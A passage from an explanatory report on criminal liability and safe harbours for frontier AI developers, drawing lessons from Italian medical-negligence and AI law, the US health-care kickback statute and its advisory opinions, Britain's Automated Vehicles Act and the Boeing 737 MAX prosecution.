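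The bill would remove much of the argument over labels, but it would still require the recommendations to suit the patient, so a surgeon who slightly misjudged which guideline to follow could still lose the protection. The pandemic rule did not have this problem because it did not depend on guidelines.

### Does protection based on guidelines change outcomes?

The most direct evidence comes from American civil claims for compensation, not prosecutions. *Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety, Not Reduce Liability Claims Paid by Physicians* (Kachalia, Little and colleagues, 2014) examined 266 malpractice claims from Oregon. Reviewers looked for guidelines relevant to each claim, judged whether the care had followed them, and asked whether a hypothetical safe harbour would have changed the result. The result would have changed in the doctor's favour in only 1%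 of the claims, or about three.

A safe harbour of this kind changes the outcome of a claim only if a guideline covers the disputed decision, the doctor followed it and the patient would otherwise have won. Few claims meet all three conditions. As their title suggests, Kachalia and colleagues saw more promise in preventing injuries, which doctors might do by following guidelines more often.

The study could not measure that change in behaviour, because the doctors had treated their patients without a safe harbour. It also covered only cases that became claims, so it could not show whether legal protection would have reduced unnecessary scans. The reviewers had to predict how a court would have applied a law that did not exist.

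In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in four specialties use approved guidelines as a defence to malpractice claims. The state's insurance regulator found no measurable effect on claims, settlement costs or insurance premiums. Doctors hardly ever used the defence in court.

No later study seems to have tested a guideline-based safe harbour in operation, but *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) measured the effect of removing liability altogether. Active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, while their families could. Frakes and Gruber compared the two groups, also using base closures that sent patients to civilian hospitals, and estimated that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

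This result is stronger evidence of defensive medicine than the Italian surveys, because it comes from treatment records rather than doctors' accounts of their own behaviour. It supports the basic claim that fear of legal liability produces wasteful care. It does not show that a guideline defence would prevent that waste, since doctors can rely on complete immunity far more easily than on a defence with conditions.

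These American findings all concern financial liability, which an insurer usually covers. Doctors might respond more strongly to protection from prison and a criminal record. However, protection at trial would do little for a doctor who mainly fears the investigation. Nobody seems to have measured the separate effect of Italy's 2012 or 2017 law on defensive medicine.

### The AI offence that Italy adopted in 2026

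Italy's general AI law, no. 132 of 2025, required the government to draft one or more offences centred on failing to adopt AI safety measures, but did not itself make that failure a crime (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). The government approved a first draft on 10 June 2026 and a final version on 4 August. Legislative Decree no. 160 took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

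The decree adds article 437-bis to the criminal code, which makes it a crime to fail to adopt the technical safety measures or human oversight required for high-risk AI systems, if the failure endangers life or safety. In the draft, the offence applied to people who designed, trained, produced, marketed or professionally used such a system. The danger must be concrete, so missing paperwork alone is not enough. Nobody needs to have been hurt.

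The penalty for an omission is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if it endangers state security. Unlawfully altering a high-risk system carries two to six years, or three to ten if it endangers state security. The draft had also applied the higher ranges to dangers to public safety, but according to NT+ Diritto, the final decree puts those dangers in the lower range.

The June draft punished intentional omissions and, with a reduced sentence, grossly negligent ones. In the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the government wrote that it wanted to punish only glaring failures of care, not every departure from a technical standard in a field that changes quickly and has competing national, European and international standards.

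The final decree probably kept that threshold for developers. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, still treated gross negligence as punishable and reported one late change, a separate rule for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight. A hospital or factory that merely neglected to supervise its AI may therefore face less criminal exposure than it would have under the draft.

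A developer can be grossly negligent without noticing the danger, so this threshold gives developers less reason to avoid testing than a recklessness threshold does. An Italian prosecutor could argue that releasing a high-risk system without serious testing was itself grossly negligent.

The government said it modelled its threshold on article 590-sexies, but the two are only loosely similar. That article does not mention gross negligence, which the joint sections read into it in 2018, and it protects only professionals who follow guidelines. The draft AI offence excused slight negligence by anyone, including a developer with no recognised standard to follow. In this it is closer to the pandemic rule, though its explanatory report, unlike that rule, lists no factors for judges to weigh, such as limited scientific knowledge.

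The protection may also disappear if the danger causes a death, because a prosecutor could then charge the developer with ordinary negligent homicide, which requires only slight negligence. The developer could not rely on Article 590-sexies, which applies only to health professionals. A developer whose negligence was too slight for a conviction for creating the danger could therefore still be convicted of the homicide, if the prosecution could prove causation.

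### Would following a standard protect a developer?

The draft did not make compliance with a standard a defence. Meta complained in *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act* (2026), a July submission to the Chamber of Deputies, that the draft contained no safe harbour and did not refer to harmonised standards. A developer could meet every requirement of the EU's AI Act, obtain a certificate and still face prosecution if a judge thought its measures unsuitable. Meta predicted that companies would restrict their products in Italy to protect engineers and compliance staff from prison.

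Meta has an interest in weaker liability, and it overstated the penalty for endangering a person's life. It gave the range as three to ten years, but the draft reserved that range for altering a system in a way that endangered the public or the state. Meta's complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because the draft punished failure to take measures "suitable" for preventing malfunctions, and experts may disagree about which measures are suitable until after something has gone wrong.

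Compliance should still help a defendant. Rinaldini expected the AI Act's duties to become a standard for judging a company's precautions. A developer that had met them all could argue that it had done everything the law required, or at least that any failure was not gross. However, compliance is only evidence and does not prevent an investigation.

The timetable weakens even this protection. Tufarelli and La Porta (2026) describe an EU regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, that was meant to make the AI Act's application more proportionate and predictable. According to Meta, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems now apply only from 2 December 2027. Italy's offence took effect 14 months before the European duties that would define much of it. A defendant could argue that no measures were yet compulsory, while a prosecutor could look for them in other safety laws. Starting the offence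 and the duties together would have been fairer.

Meta asked Parliament to punish an omission only if it breached a specific AI Act duty that applied to the accused. Developers would have known much more clearly what they had to do under this narrower offence. But a developer could have ignored a known danger without committing the offence if no duty covered that danger. Critics found the same gap in Ofcom's codes.

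Companies have a compliance defence that individuals lack. Under a 2001 decree, a company is liable for certain crimes committed in its interest unless it shows that it had adopted and effectively applied a suitable system for preventing them. Rinaldini advises companies to map their AI systems, decide which are high-risk and keep records of their controls. A company that finds no high-risk systems may need only to document that conclusion. This is sensible for a small firm, but it gives a company that wants to avoid the rules a reason to understate the risk of its systems.

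The draft set the company's penalty at 600 to 1,000 "quotas". At the usual value of roughly €258 to €1,549 per quota, the fine would be about €155,000 to €1.5 million, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. The court could also suspend licences, exclude the company from public contracts and subsidies, or ban it from advertising. The government left out a complete ban on doing business because it considered one disproportionate. For a large developer, the threat to its executives' liberty is therefore likely to matter much more than the fine.

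### What medicine has that frontier AI lacks

Italy's offence may not cover most frontier models. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use, such as controlling critical infrastructure or serving as a safety component of a regulated product, and it regulates general-purpose models separately. A company that builds a hospital triage system on a chatbot model could fall within article 437-bis, while the developer of the underlying model might not. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face probably fell outside it too, because they were being used in an internal test and not for a high-risk use.

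Italy could extend the offence to frontier developers and add a defence copied from article 590-sexies. This would protect a developer that followed a recognised testing standard suitable for its model and made only a slight technical mistake in applying it. The defence would fail if the developer used tests designed for chatbots on a new model that could act independently on the internet, or if no standard covered the model's newest abilities. A careful developer would most need the defence after a serious AI accident, but the main disputes would then probably be about these two points, where the defence is weakest.

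Medical guidelines often rest on trials and on records of thousands of similar patients. Frontier developers have no comparable record of catastrophes to show which precautions work, and a new model may behave differently from the last. Existing AI safety standards also leave many important choices to the company.

A bad guideline also does damage more slowly in medicine than in AI. Doctors apply it to one patient at a time, and other doctors may notice that patients are getting worse. A frontier developer can release one faulty model to millions of users in a day, so a mistake in the standard could cause a great deal of harm before anyone corrected it. It is therefore safer for criminal courts to give weight to medical guidelines, which also have better evidence behind them.

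## The US health-care kickback law: a broad crime with published exceptions and advance opinions

American law also protects people in health care who follow published conditions on payments between businesses. The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a felony to pay for referrals in public health programmes such as Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. A company unsure whether a planned deal is legal can ask a regulator for a binding opinion before signing.

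### A crime that covers ordinary business

The statute, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Criminal Penalties for Acts Involving Federal Health Care Programs*, applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" offers, pays, asks for or accepts "any remuneration" in return for referring patients, or for ordering or recommending something that a federal health programme pays for. The payer and the recipient each face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Until 2018 the maximums were five years and $25,000.

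Cheap office rent, a discount on surgical supplies or a fee for advice can all be remuneration. Suppose a hospital pays a cardiologist to train its nurses, and the cardiologist refers patients to that hospital. Even if the training is excellent and the fee is fair, the hospital may have committed a felony if it also intends the fee to encourage further referrals.

That breadth comes largely from Judge Weis's appeal court opinion in *United States v. Greber* (1985). Alvin Greber was a cardiologist whose company supplied heart monitors that patients wore for about a day. The company billed Medicare and, according to the prosecution, passed 40% of each payment, up to $65 per patient, to the referring doctor. Greber called these payments "interpretation fees", though he had sometimes evaluated the data himself. He had testified in an earlier civil case that a doctor who didn't get the fee "wouldn't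 be using our service".

Greber argued that a fee for real work could be a crime only if its sole purpose was to win referrals. The court held that a payment violates the statute "if one purpose of the payment was to induce future referrals". It reasoned that such a fee can lead to unnecessary Medicare spending even if the doctor does some work for it. The evidence against Greber was strong, but the test also covers the hospital that pays for training.

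At least three other federal appeals courts have used the "one purpose" test, according to Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Adopts One Purpose Test Under Federal Health Care Anti-Kickback Statute*. Yet LSU Law Center's *The Everyone-Does-It Defense* recounts that lawyers continued to structure deals that broke the rule. One complained in 1990 of "case law that says everybody goes to jail", and said that in practice lawyers had to ask which deals would interest a prosecutor. Having to guess this favours companies that have experienced lawyers and are willing to take risks, and those companies are not necessarily the careful ones.

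### What a safe harbour requires

Congress had already exempted properly disclosed discounts and the wages of genuine employees. In 1987 it ordered the health department to write more exceptions, out of concern that the statute covered "relatively innocuous" business arrangements (HHS-OIG, *Medicare and State Health Care Programs*, 2020). The department's Office of Inspector General (HHS-OIG), which investigates fraud, published the first safe harbours in July 1991, in ten areas including rent, equipment hire and investments.

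One of the most widely used covers payments for personal services, such as the cardiologist's training fee. Under eCFR's *§ 1001.952 Exceptions*, the current text of the regulation, the arrangement must meet all six of these conditions:

1. The agreement is in writing, and both parties have signed it.
2. It covers and specifies all the services provided.
3. It lasts at least one year.
4. The parties set the method of calculating payment in advance, at fair market value and without taking account of the volume or value of referrals.
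5. The services do not involve promoting anything illegal.
6. The services do not exceed what is reasonably necessary for a commercially reasonable purpose.

Signing a contract and describing the services is mostly paperwork, although it leaves a record for investigators. The payment condition does far more to prevent abuse because it removes the reward for each extra referral. Greber's fees would not have met it, since they rose with every patient. The limit on the amount of work stops a hospital from buying referrals with training sessions that nobody needs.

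A fixed fee does not guarantee protection. *Office of Inspector General Highlights Flat Fee Structures Not Immune From Anti-Kickback* (Namkung, 2025) describes a device company that proposed to pay a flat annual fee to a software vendor that helped it sell surgical devices. HHS-OIG refused to approve the arrangement.

A deal that meets every condition of a safe harbour is not a criminal offence, and the government cannot use it as a ground for excluding a company from its health programmes. The deal is also protected from civil claims that depend on a kickback, including those under the False Claims Act, which lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf over bills that result from a kickback. According to Goodwin's *2026 OIG Advisory Opinions* (2026), a discussion among the firm's lawyers, the government recovered almost $7 billion under that Act in a single year, nearly $6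 billion of it from health-care and life-sciences companies. A safe harbour that protected AI developers only from prosecution would be worth much less to them than one that also covered civil claims.

At trial, American courts have generally treated a safe harbour as a defence that the defendant must prove. The six conditions are precise enough that a company can keep most of the necessary evidence from the start, whereas a developer with a general duty to take "reasonable precautions" can't be sure what evidence it will need. Fair market value is harder to prove because expert witnesses can disagree about it.

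### Deals outside every safe harbour

A deal that misses a condition loses its automatic protection, but that does not make it illegal. If the hospital and the cardiologist forget to sign their contract, a prosecutor still has to prove the offence. HHS-OIG judges such arrangements on all the facts, including what the parties intended.

The physician self-referral law, by contrast, is a civil law that bars Medicare payment for certain services when the referring doctor has a financial relationship with the provider. Liability is strict, so a provider that departs even slightly from an exception may have to repay the government. The exceptions therefore set the limits of what is allowed. Safe harbours under the kickback law can be much narrower without banning useful deals, because a company outside them breaks the law only if it acted with a guilty mind. If legislators created a strict liability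 offence for AI, they would have to foresee every useful kind of release and write an exception for it.

Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was wrong. In *Hanlester Network v. Shalala* (1995), the federal appeals court for the western states went further, requiring proof that defendants knew the kickback law prohibited their payments and specifically intended to disobey it. Congress rejected that reading in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, and the statute now says that a defendant "need not have actual knowledge of this section" or specific intent to violate it.

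Congress left the word "willfully" in the statute, and in *Hart v. McKesson* (2024) the federal appeals court in New York held that defendants must still know that their conduct is unlawful in some way, even if they don't know which law it breaks. An owner who disguises referral fees with false invoices probably knows this, but one who discloses everything to a competent lawyer and follows the advice probably does not. Taking legal advice therefore protects careful people even outside a safe harbour.

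Copying this mental element into an AI offence would be a mistake. A chief executive might know that a model was dangerous but sincerely believe that no law prohibited its release. With few AI laws in force, jurors could easily accept that the belief was sincere. Recklessness suits an AI offence better because it depends on awareness of the risk rather than awareness of the law.

### Asking the regulator first

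Congress created advisory opinions in 1996 for companies that wanted more certainty. HHS-OIG's *Advisory Opinions FAQs* explain that only someone who is taking part in an arrangement, or plans to, can ask about it. HHS-OIG does not answer hypothetical questions, give general interpretations of the law or approve model contracts.

The request must name the parties, describe the deal in detail and include the relevant documents or drafts of them. If the applicant is a corporation, its chief executive or a comparable officer must certify that the information is true and complete, with criminal penalties for lying. The facts can be very specific. For example, HHS-OIG's *AO 26-04* (2026) records that a doctor would give 290 of a surgery centre's 1,000 shares to an investor who, the applicant certified, did not work in a health-care profession.

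HHS-OIG decides within ten business days whether to accept a request, reject it or seek more information, according to its *Advisory Opinion Process*. By law it should then issue an opinion within 60 days, not counting time spent waiting for facts or expert advice. Greg Demske, one of the lawyers in Goodwin's discussion, said that 60 days "never happens" and that six months is a realistic minimum in most cases. The fee is usually under $10,000. Demske also valued the discussions with officials because they let applicants change a plan to reduce its risks.

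A favourable opinion binds the health department only in favour of the applicant, and only if the facts were accurate. Competitors can read a published version with names removed, but they cannot rely on it or use it in court to prove their innocence. HHS-OIG says its opinions do not bind other departments, so the Justice Department could in theory still prosecute.

Such a prosecution would be difficult. Under HHS-OIG's 1998 rule, *Medicare and State Health Care Programs*, the office consults the Justice Department before issuing opinions. A defendant who had disclosed the whole plan and received approval would also have strong evidence of not acting willfully. But an AI law that relied on such opinions should expressly bind prosecutors, including state ones. Otherwise Florida's attorney general could charge a developer that a federal regulator had cleared.

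HHS-OIG can withdraw a favourable opinion if the arrangement, the law or medical technology changes. It does not routinely monitor for changes, so applicants have to go back to it themselves. If it withdraws an opinion, it will not penalise a company that relied on the opinion in good faith and promptly stops the arrangement.

An unfavourable opinion does not prohibit an arrangement or establish that it is illegal, because HHS-OIG does not judge intent. Bass, Berry & Sims' *HHS-OIG Year in Review* explains that the office approves an arrangement only if the risk is low enough that the parties' intentions hardly matter. A prosecutor also cannot use a company's failure to request an opinion as evidence of guilt. Britain's scheme for authorising tests of image generators would be fairer with a similar rule.

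Few companies ask for an advisory opinion. Bass, Berry & Sims count 22 opinions in 2022, 15 in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The number rose again in 2026, when the 21st opinion appeared on 25 November, according to HHS-OIG's *Advisory Opinions*. Nine of the first ten that year were favourable, but this is weak evidence of leniency because an applicant that expects an unfavourable opinion can withdraw before HHS-OIG issues it.

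Some applicants want an unfavorable opinion. Demske said companies increasingly ask about a practice they believe a competitor already uses, hoping HHS-OIG will condemn it. They still have to certify that they plan to enter the arrangement themselves. HHS-OIG lists one 2026 decision, on a home health agency's payments for referral software, as "Unfavorable opinion requested". AI developers could use the same tactic against a rival's product.

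### The 2020 rules

Medicare traditionally paid for each service, so a kickback could lead directly to unnecessary tests. Newer payment schemes reward providers for keeping patients healthy or reducing costs, which often requires hospitals, doctors and technology companies to share staff, data and savings. Providers complained that the kickback law had a "chilling effect" on this cooperation. For example, a hospital that gave a family doctor free software for monitoring patients at home might appear to be buying referrals.

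HHS-OIG responded with new safe harbours, which it proposed in October 2019 and put into effect in January 2021. Three of them cover "value-based" care and give companies more freedom as they take on more financial risk:

| Financial risk the parties accept | What they can exchange |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Services, equipment and other help in kind |
| A substantial share of losses | Help in kind and money |
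| Full responsibility for costs | Help in kind and money |

A provider that loses money when care costs too much has less reason to order useless tests, so HHS-OIG can worry less about payments that encourage them. But the provider may be tempted to skimp on treatment, and HHS-OIG included safeguards against that as well.

The office said it wanted to protect beneficial deals "without opening the door to fraudulent or abusive conduct". It excluded drug manufacturers, laboratory companies and several other kinds of business from the value-based safe harbours, citing a higher risk of fraud and their limited role in coordinating care. It mostly excluded medical device makers too, but they can use a separate route for digital health technology. A new safe harbour for donated cybersecurity tools is open to everyone.

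Most of the 337 comments on the proposal supported it, though a few opposed the value-based exceptions because of the risk of fraud. Many supporters stood to gain from looser rules, so we can't tell from their complaints how much good care the old law had prevented. Still, AI law could sensibly borrow the idea of tiers. A regulator might ask less of a developer that releases a model to 100 supervised testers than of one that publishes it for anyone to download.

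Updating the rules takes time. The 2020 changes took effect about 15 months after they were proposed. HHS-OIG invites suggestions for safe harbours every year and received 13 in the latest round, all still under review at the end of March (HHS-OIG, 2026).

### Do companies crowd into the safe harbours?

Surgery centres offer the best glimpse of how companies behave. Doctors often own shares in the centres where they operate, and their share of the profits can be a disguised payment for sending patients there. The safe harbours for these centres generally require doctor-investors to earn at least a third of their medical income from procedures suitable for a surgery centre. If the centre serves several specialties, they must normally also perform a third of those procedures at the centre.

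Group practices with members who never operate struggle to meet these tests. According to Mondaq's *ASCs Make Comeback With Multispecialty Ownership Groups*, some groups changed how they distributed profits to "more closely mirror" the safe harbour standards, but still gave non-operating doctors a share, which the safe harbour was meant to exclude.

Lawyers also advise clients whose arrangements fall outside a safe harbour. McDonald Hopkins' *Navigating Ownership and Succession Planning for Ambulatory Surgery Centers* recommends documenting good-faith efforts to comply and the business purpose of each arrangement, and warns against waiving the ownership rules for selected investors. Refusing selective waivers makes it harder to reward a doctor for referrals, but the documentation may only make such payments easier to defend.

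Simpler deals also fall outside the safe harbours. Goodwin describes a company that offered surgery centres a discount on cataract supplies if an affiliated practice bought its software at full price. The discount safe harbour did not apply because two separate businesses were involved, but HHS-OIG approved the plan as low-risk. According to Hall Render, it did the same in December 2025 for vaccine discounts that failed some of that safe harbour's technical requirements.

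This evidence suggests that companies use the safe harbours as a template and depart from them when a deal is profitable enough. But it comes from lawyers and individual deals, not from a count of how many companies comply with the safe harbours, imitate them or ignore them. Lawyers mostly see clients who ask for advice, so they may overestimate how closely the industry follows the rules.

### An AI developer asks before release

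Suppose Congress made it a crime to release a frontier model recklessly and let developers ask a regulator before release whether their safeguards were sufficient. A developer would submit its test results, its safeguards and its plans for who could use the model, and the chief executive would certify them. A favourable answer would protect that release from prosecution, unless the developer had hidden something or later changed the model significantly.

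Speed would be the obvious problem with advance opinions on AI models. If five developers each asked about six releases a year, the regulator would receive 30 requests a year, more than the 22 opinions HHS-OIG issued in 2022. If each answer took six months, a developer with a release every two months would have three requests waiting at once. Many models would be out of date before the regulator approved them. Developers also add tools and adjust safeguards after release, and each important change could end the opinion's protection.

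The regulator could save time by reviewing the testing plan while the developer was still training the model, then checking the results just before release. That would work if the results were as expected, but if the tests revealed an unexpected ability, the regulator would have to do a fresh review when the developer was under the most pressure to launch.

Expertise is a harder problem, because HHS-OIG mostly applies legal rules to facts that the applicant has certified, and it refuses to decide whether a price is fair market value. When two companies certified in 2025 that their telehealth payments met every condition of the personal services safe harbour, HHS-OIG relied on that certification, as Bass, Berry & Sims report. Deciding whether an AI model's safeguards are good enough is similar to deciding whether a price is fair market value. An AI regulator that accepted a developer's certificate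 on that point would reward box-ticking. To avoid that, it would need its own staff to attack the model and look for failures, or outside testers whom the developer could not choose.

Mistakes would also be harder to correct. A hospital can stop making a payment when HHS-OIG withdraws its approval, but a developer that has published a model for download cannot retrieve every copy.

A developer with worrying test results might not ask for an advance opinion. If the regulator warned that the safeguards were inadequate and the developer released the model anyway, the warning would be strong evidence of recklessness. Voluntary opinions would therefore attract mainly careful developers with good results. Compulsory licensing before release would cover the others too, but every developer would have to wait for a licence.

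Advance opinions look more practical for safety tests than for releases. Before running agents with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI did in July 2026, a laboratory could ask whether its test environment was secure enough. Inspectors could examine the network connections and try to break out of the environment. They would not have to predict what millions of users might do with the model. The laboratory could also reuse the approved environment for later models until they became too capable for it to contain.

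## Advance approval: self-driving vehicles, Boeing and AI licensing

Unlike health-care companies, which can go ahead with a deal without asking for an advisory opinion, makers of self-driving cars in Britain will need approval in advance. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company must get it from a minister before its customers can legally leave the driving to the car. Once it has approval, its main criminal risk under the Act comes from what it told the government, not from how the car drives.

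### How a car gets approval

The Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test". Its maker must have designed or adapted it so that a feature lets it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road in order to step in immediately, so a system that steers well but needs a person to keep watching does not qualify.

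One authorisation can cover a single car or every car of a type. If it covers a type, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a description specific enough for the minister's assessment to apply equally to each car.

Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Ministers must turn this standard into a Statement of Safety Principles, which the Secretary of State then uses to judge each application.

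No company can prove that it meets this standard through road testing alone. About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year, over more than 300 billion vehicle miles, or roughly one death per 200 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles even match that rate, a company would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death. The minister will therefore have to rely heavily on simulations, near-miss data and internal test records, nearly all of which the company produces.

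Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. A service with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, such as a driverless taxi, also needs a licensed operator. If authorised cars start running red lights, the government can withdraw the authorisation, fine the company or order it to fix the problem. These are civil sanctions. Under an earlier Act of 2018, an insurer compensates crash victims whether or not anyone is convicted.

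### The person in the driving seat

Under section 47, a "user-in-charge" commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven while the self-driving feature is engaged. If a woman is reading her email while her authorised car drives her along a motorway, and the car hits a van while changing lanes, she is not guilty of careless driving, though she might have been if she had been driving.

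Parliament had a good reason for this. The Act lets her stop watching the road, so punishing her for failing to see the van would be unfair. The threat of prosecution would also make cautious owners keep watching the road, and the car would lose most of its usefulness. This is one of the clearest cases of overdeterrence in the subject, and the Act removes almost all of it.

The protection has limits. If the car signals the user-in-charge to take over and she has not done so by the end of a set period, she becomes responsible for the driving again. She remains responsible throughout for matters such as insurance and the condition of the tyres. Section 54 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds offences for users-in-charge, under the heading of dangerous use.

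She also has to prove that she qualifies, because section 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* puts the burden of proof on anyone who relies on the immunity in criminal proceedings. That burden seems tolerable because the car should record whether the feature was engaged, but the company controls the recording system and may prefer a record that blames her.

### False and missing safety information

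Section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates two offences for companies. The first is giving the Secretary of State information that is false or misleading in a way that matters to the safety of the company's automated vehicle operations. The second is withholding safety information that the company had to provide. Both apply to applicants and to companies that already have approval, so a company can commit an offence by lying on its first application or by leaving out a required crash report years later.

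The offence of giving false information does not contain "knowingly", "recklessly" or any similar word. Honest companies need another protection, because an application may run to thousands of pages and some will contain mistakes. The Act largely follows a 2022 joint report by the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which designed the offence with a due diligence defence. A company would escape conviction if it showed that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent the wrongdoing.

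That is the same kind of reversed burden Slabe proposes for AI, but it is easier to defend here because a jury can look at who checked the figures, whether anybody complained and what happened to the complaint.

Section 25 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a more serious offence where somebody dies or is seriously injured. The prosecution must prove that accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that an incident of that kind then happened.

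For example, a company might leave out of its application tests showing that its cars often miss cyclists at dusk in the rain. If one of the cars then kills a cyclist in those conditions, the company may have committed the aggravated offence. If the car instead kills a pedestrian because its brakes fail, only the basic offence applies. The prosecution does not seem to need to prove that the minister would have refused approval after seeing the missing tests, which would be very hard. This deals with causation more neatly than section 36 does for bankers.

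Individuals as well as companies can be guilty under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Its contents list has separate sections for senior managers and for a "nominated individual", whom the company names in advance to be responsible for its information. Senior managers are liable if they consented to or connived in the company's offence, the test that Parliament later used for abuse-image tools.

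An offence of dishonesty can also deter better than one that depends on a disaster. In the earlier banking example, the expected sanction was only 1.5. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer hides a bad test result. Inspectors or a whistleblower expose this one time in ten, whether or not anything crashes, and half of those cases end in conviction. The chance of conviction is therefore 5%. Even if the sanction is 200 instead of 300, the expected sanction is 10, which outweighs a benefit of 8.

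Under a compulsory approval scheme, a company that never tests its cars at dusk may lack the evidence to support its application, and the minister can refuse it. This is a real advantage over a plain recklessness offence, because a company that hasn't run the tests has no bad results to hide.

An honest company could still put an unsafe car on the road if the minister misjudged the evidence. Other laws, such as corporate manslaughter, would still apply to a fatal crash, but the company could point to the approval as evidence that it had behaved reasonably. Parliament has accepted that some deaths will lead to fines, recalls and insurance payments but no prosecution.

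None of this has been tested, because most of the Act is not yet in force. The official text marks Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which contains the approval scheme and the information offences, as "prospective". In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of self-driving taxis and buses from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. Net Zero Compare, a website that tracks regulation, points out that ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until the Statement of Safety Principles has taken effect.

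### What the aviation regulator knew about the 737 MAX

Aviation has relied on compulsory approval for much longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved flight-control software called MCAS. If a sensor on the outside of the plane indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to pull it up.

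Boeing originally designed MCAS to operate only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre, and described it that way to the FAA. In 2016 its engineers extended MCAS to low speeds, such as those just after take-off, and gave it much more power to move the tail. The change mattered to an FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. Boeing badly wanted that group to accept a short computer course. Simulator training would have cost airlines a lot of money, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required it.

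Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, dealt with the training group. In November 2016 he flew a simulator in which MCAS operated at low speed, and he messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to the Justice Department, he and the colleague then kept the change from the group. In 2017 the group approved the short course and deleted MCAS from its report. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS either.

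But FAA test-flight staff did know of the change, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Important certification engineers and the people responsible for training told investigators that they did not. Boeing therefore won approval both because it concealed the change from one office and because several offices communicated poorly with each other.

The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had not been involved enough with MCAS, or known enough about how it worked, to assess it independently.

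### One charge against Boeing and one pilot on trial

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one crime, conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the training group. Boeing avoided trial through a deferred prosecution agreement worth about $2.5 billion. This comprised $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for relatives of the dead and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

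The FAA's certificate did not prevent this charge, because the charge was that Boeing had misled the FAA. American prosecutors had no Act like Britain's but took much the same approach, bringing charges over what the company told the regulator rather than over the design. Nobody was criminally charged for letting MCAS depend on one sensor, though that was arguably the more dangerous decision. If the offence is about honesty, it does not cover bad engineering that the company discloses.

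The agreement stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. Forkner was the only person the government charged over the 737 MAX. Prosecutors accused him of cheating airlines out of money by misleading the FAA, so they had to prove that he intended to defraud the airlines. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that the government was using him as a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

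Boeing had already accepted the government's account of what Forkner did, so his acquittal does not establish that the company was innocent. But the case suggests how blame can fall on the employee who signs the forms. Forkner did not design MCAS, choose the single sensor or promise Southwest a discount. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, paid a $1 million civil penalty for misleading investors after the first crash and was never charged with a crime.

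Britain's nominated individual could end up in a similar position. Naming somebody in advance is fairer than searching for a culprit after a crash, because that person knows the risk and can insist on seeing the evidence. But this works only if the company names somebody with the power to hold back an application, and a company that wanted to protect its directors would choose a compliance manager instead.

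Boeing's case lasted almost five years. In May 2024, a few months after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024. In May 2025 the department abandoned the prosecution in return for more than $1.1 billion, which covered penalties, safety spending and a further $444.5 million for the families. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, writing that he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest but had no authority to refuse it.

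Many of the families had wanted a trial about the deaths. O'Connor had ruled in 2022 that the passengers were legally victims of the fraud, because the crashes would not have happened without it, but the charge did not cover the deaths. Britain's aggravated offence would fit these facts better, because accurate information would have disclosed a heightened risk that the software would force the nose down near the ground, and two planes crashed that way.

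### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American proposals, none of them law, that would introduce advance checks on frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

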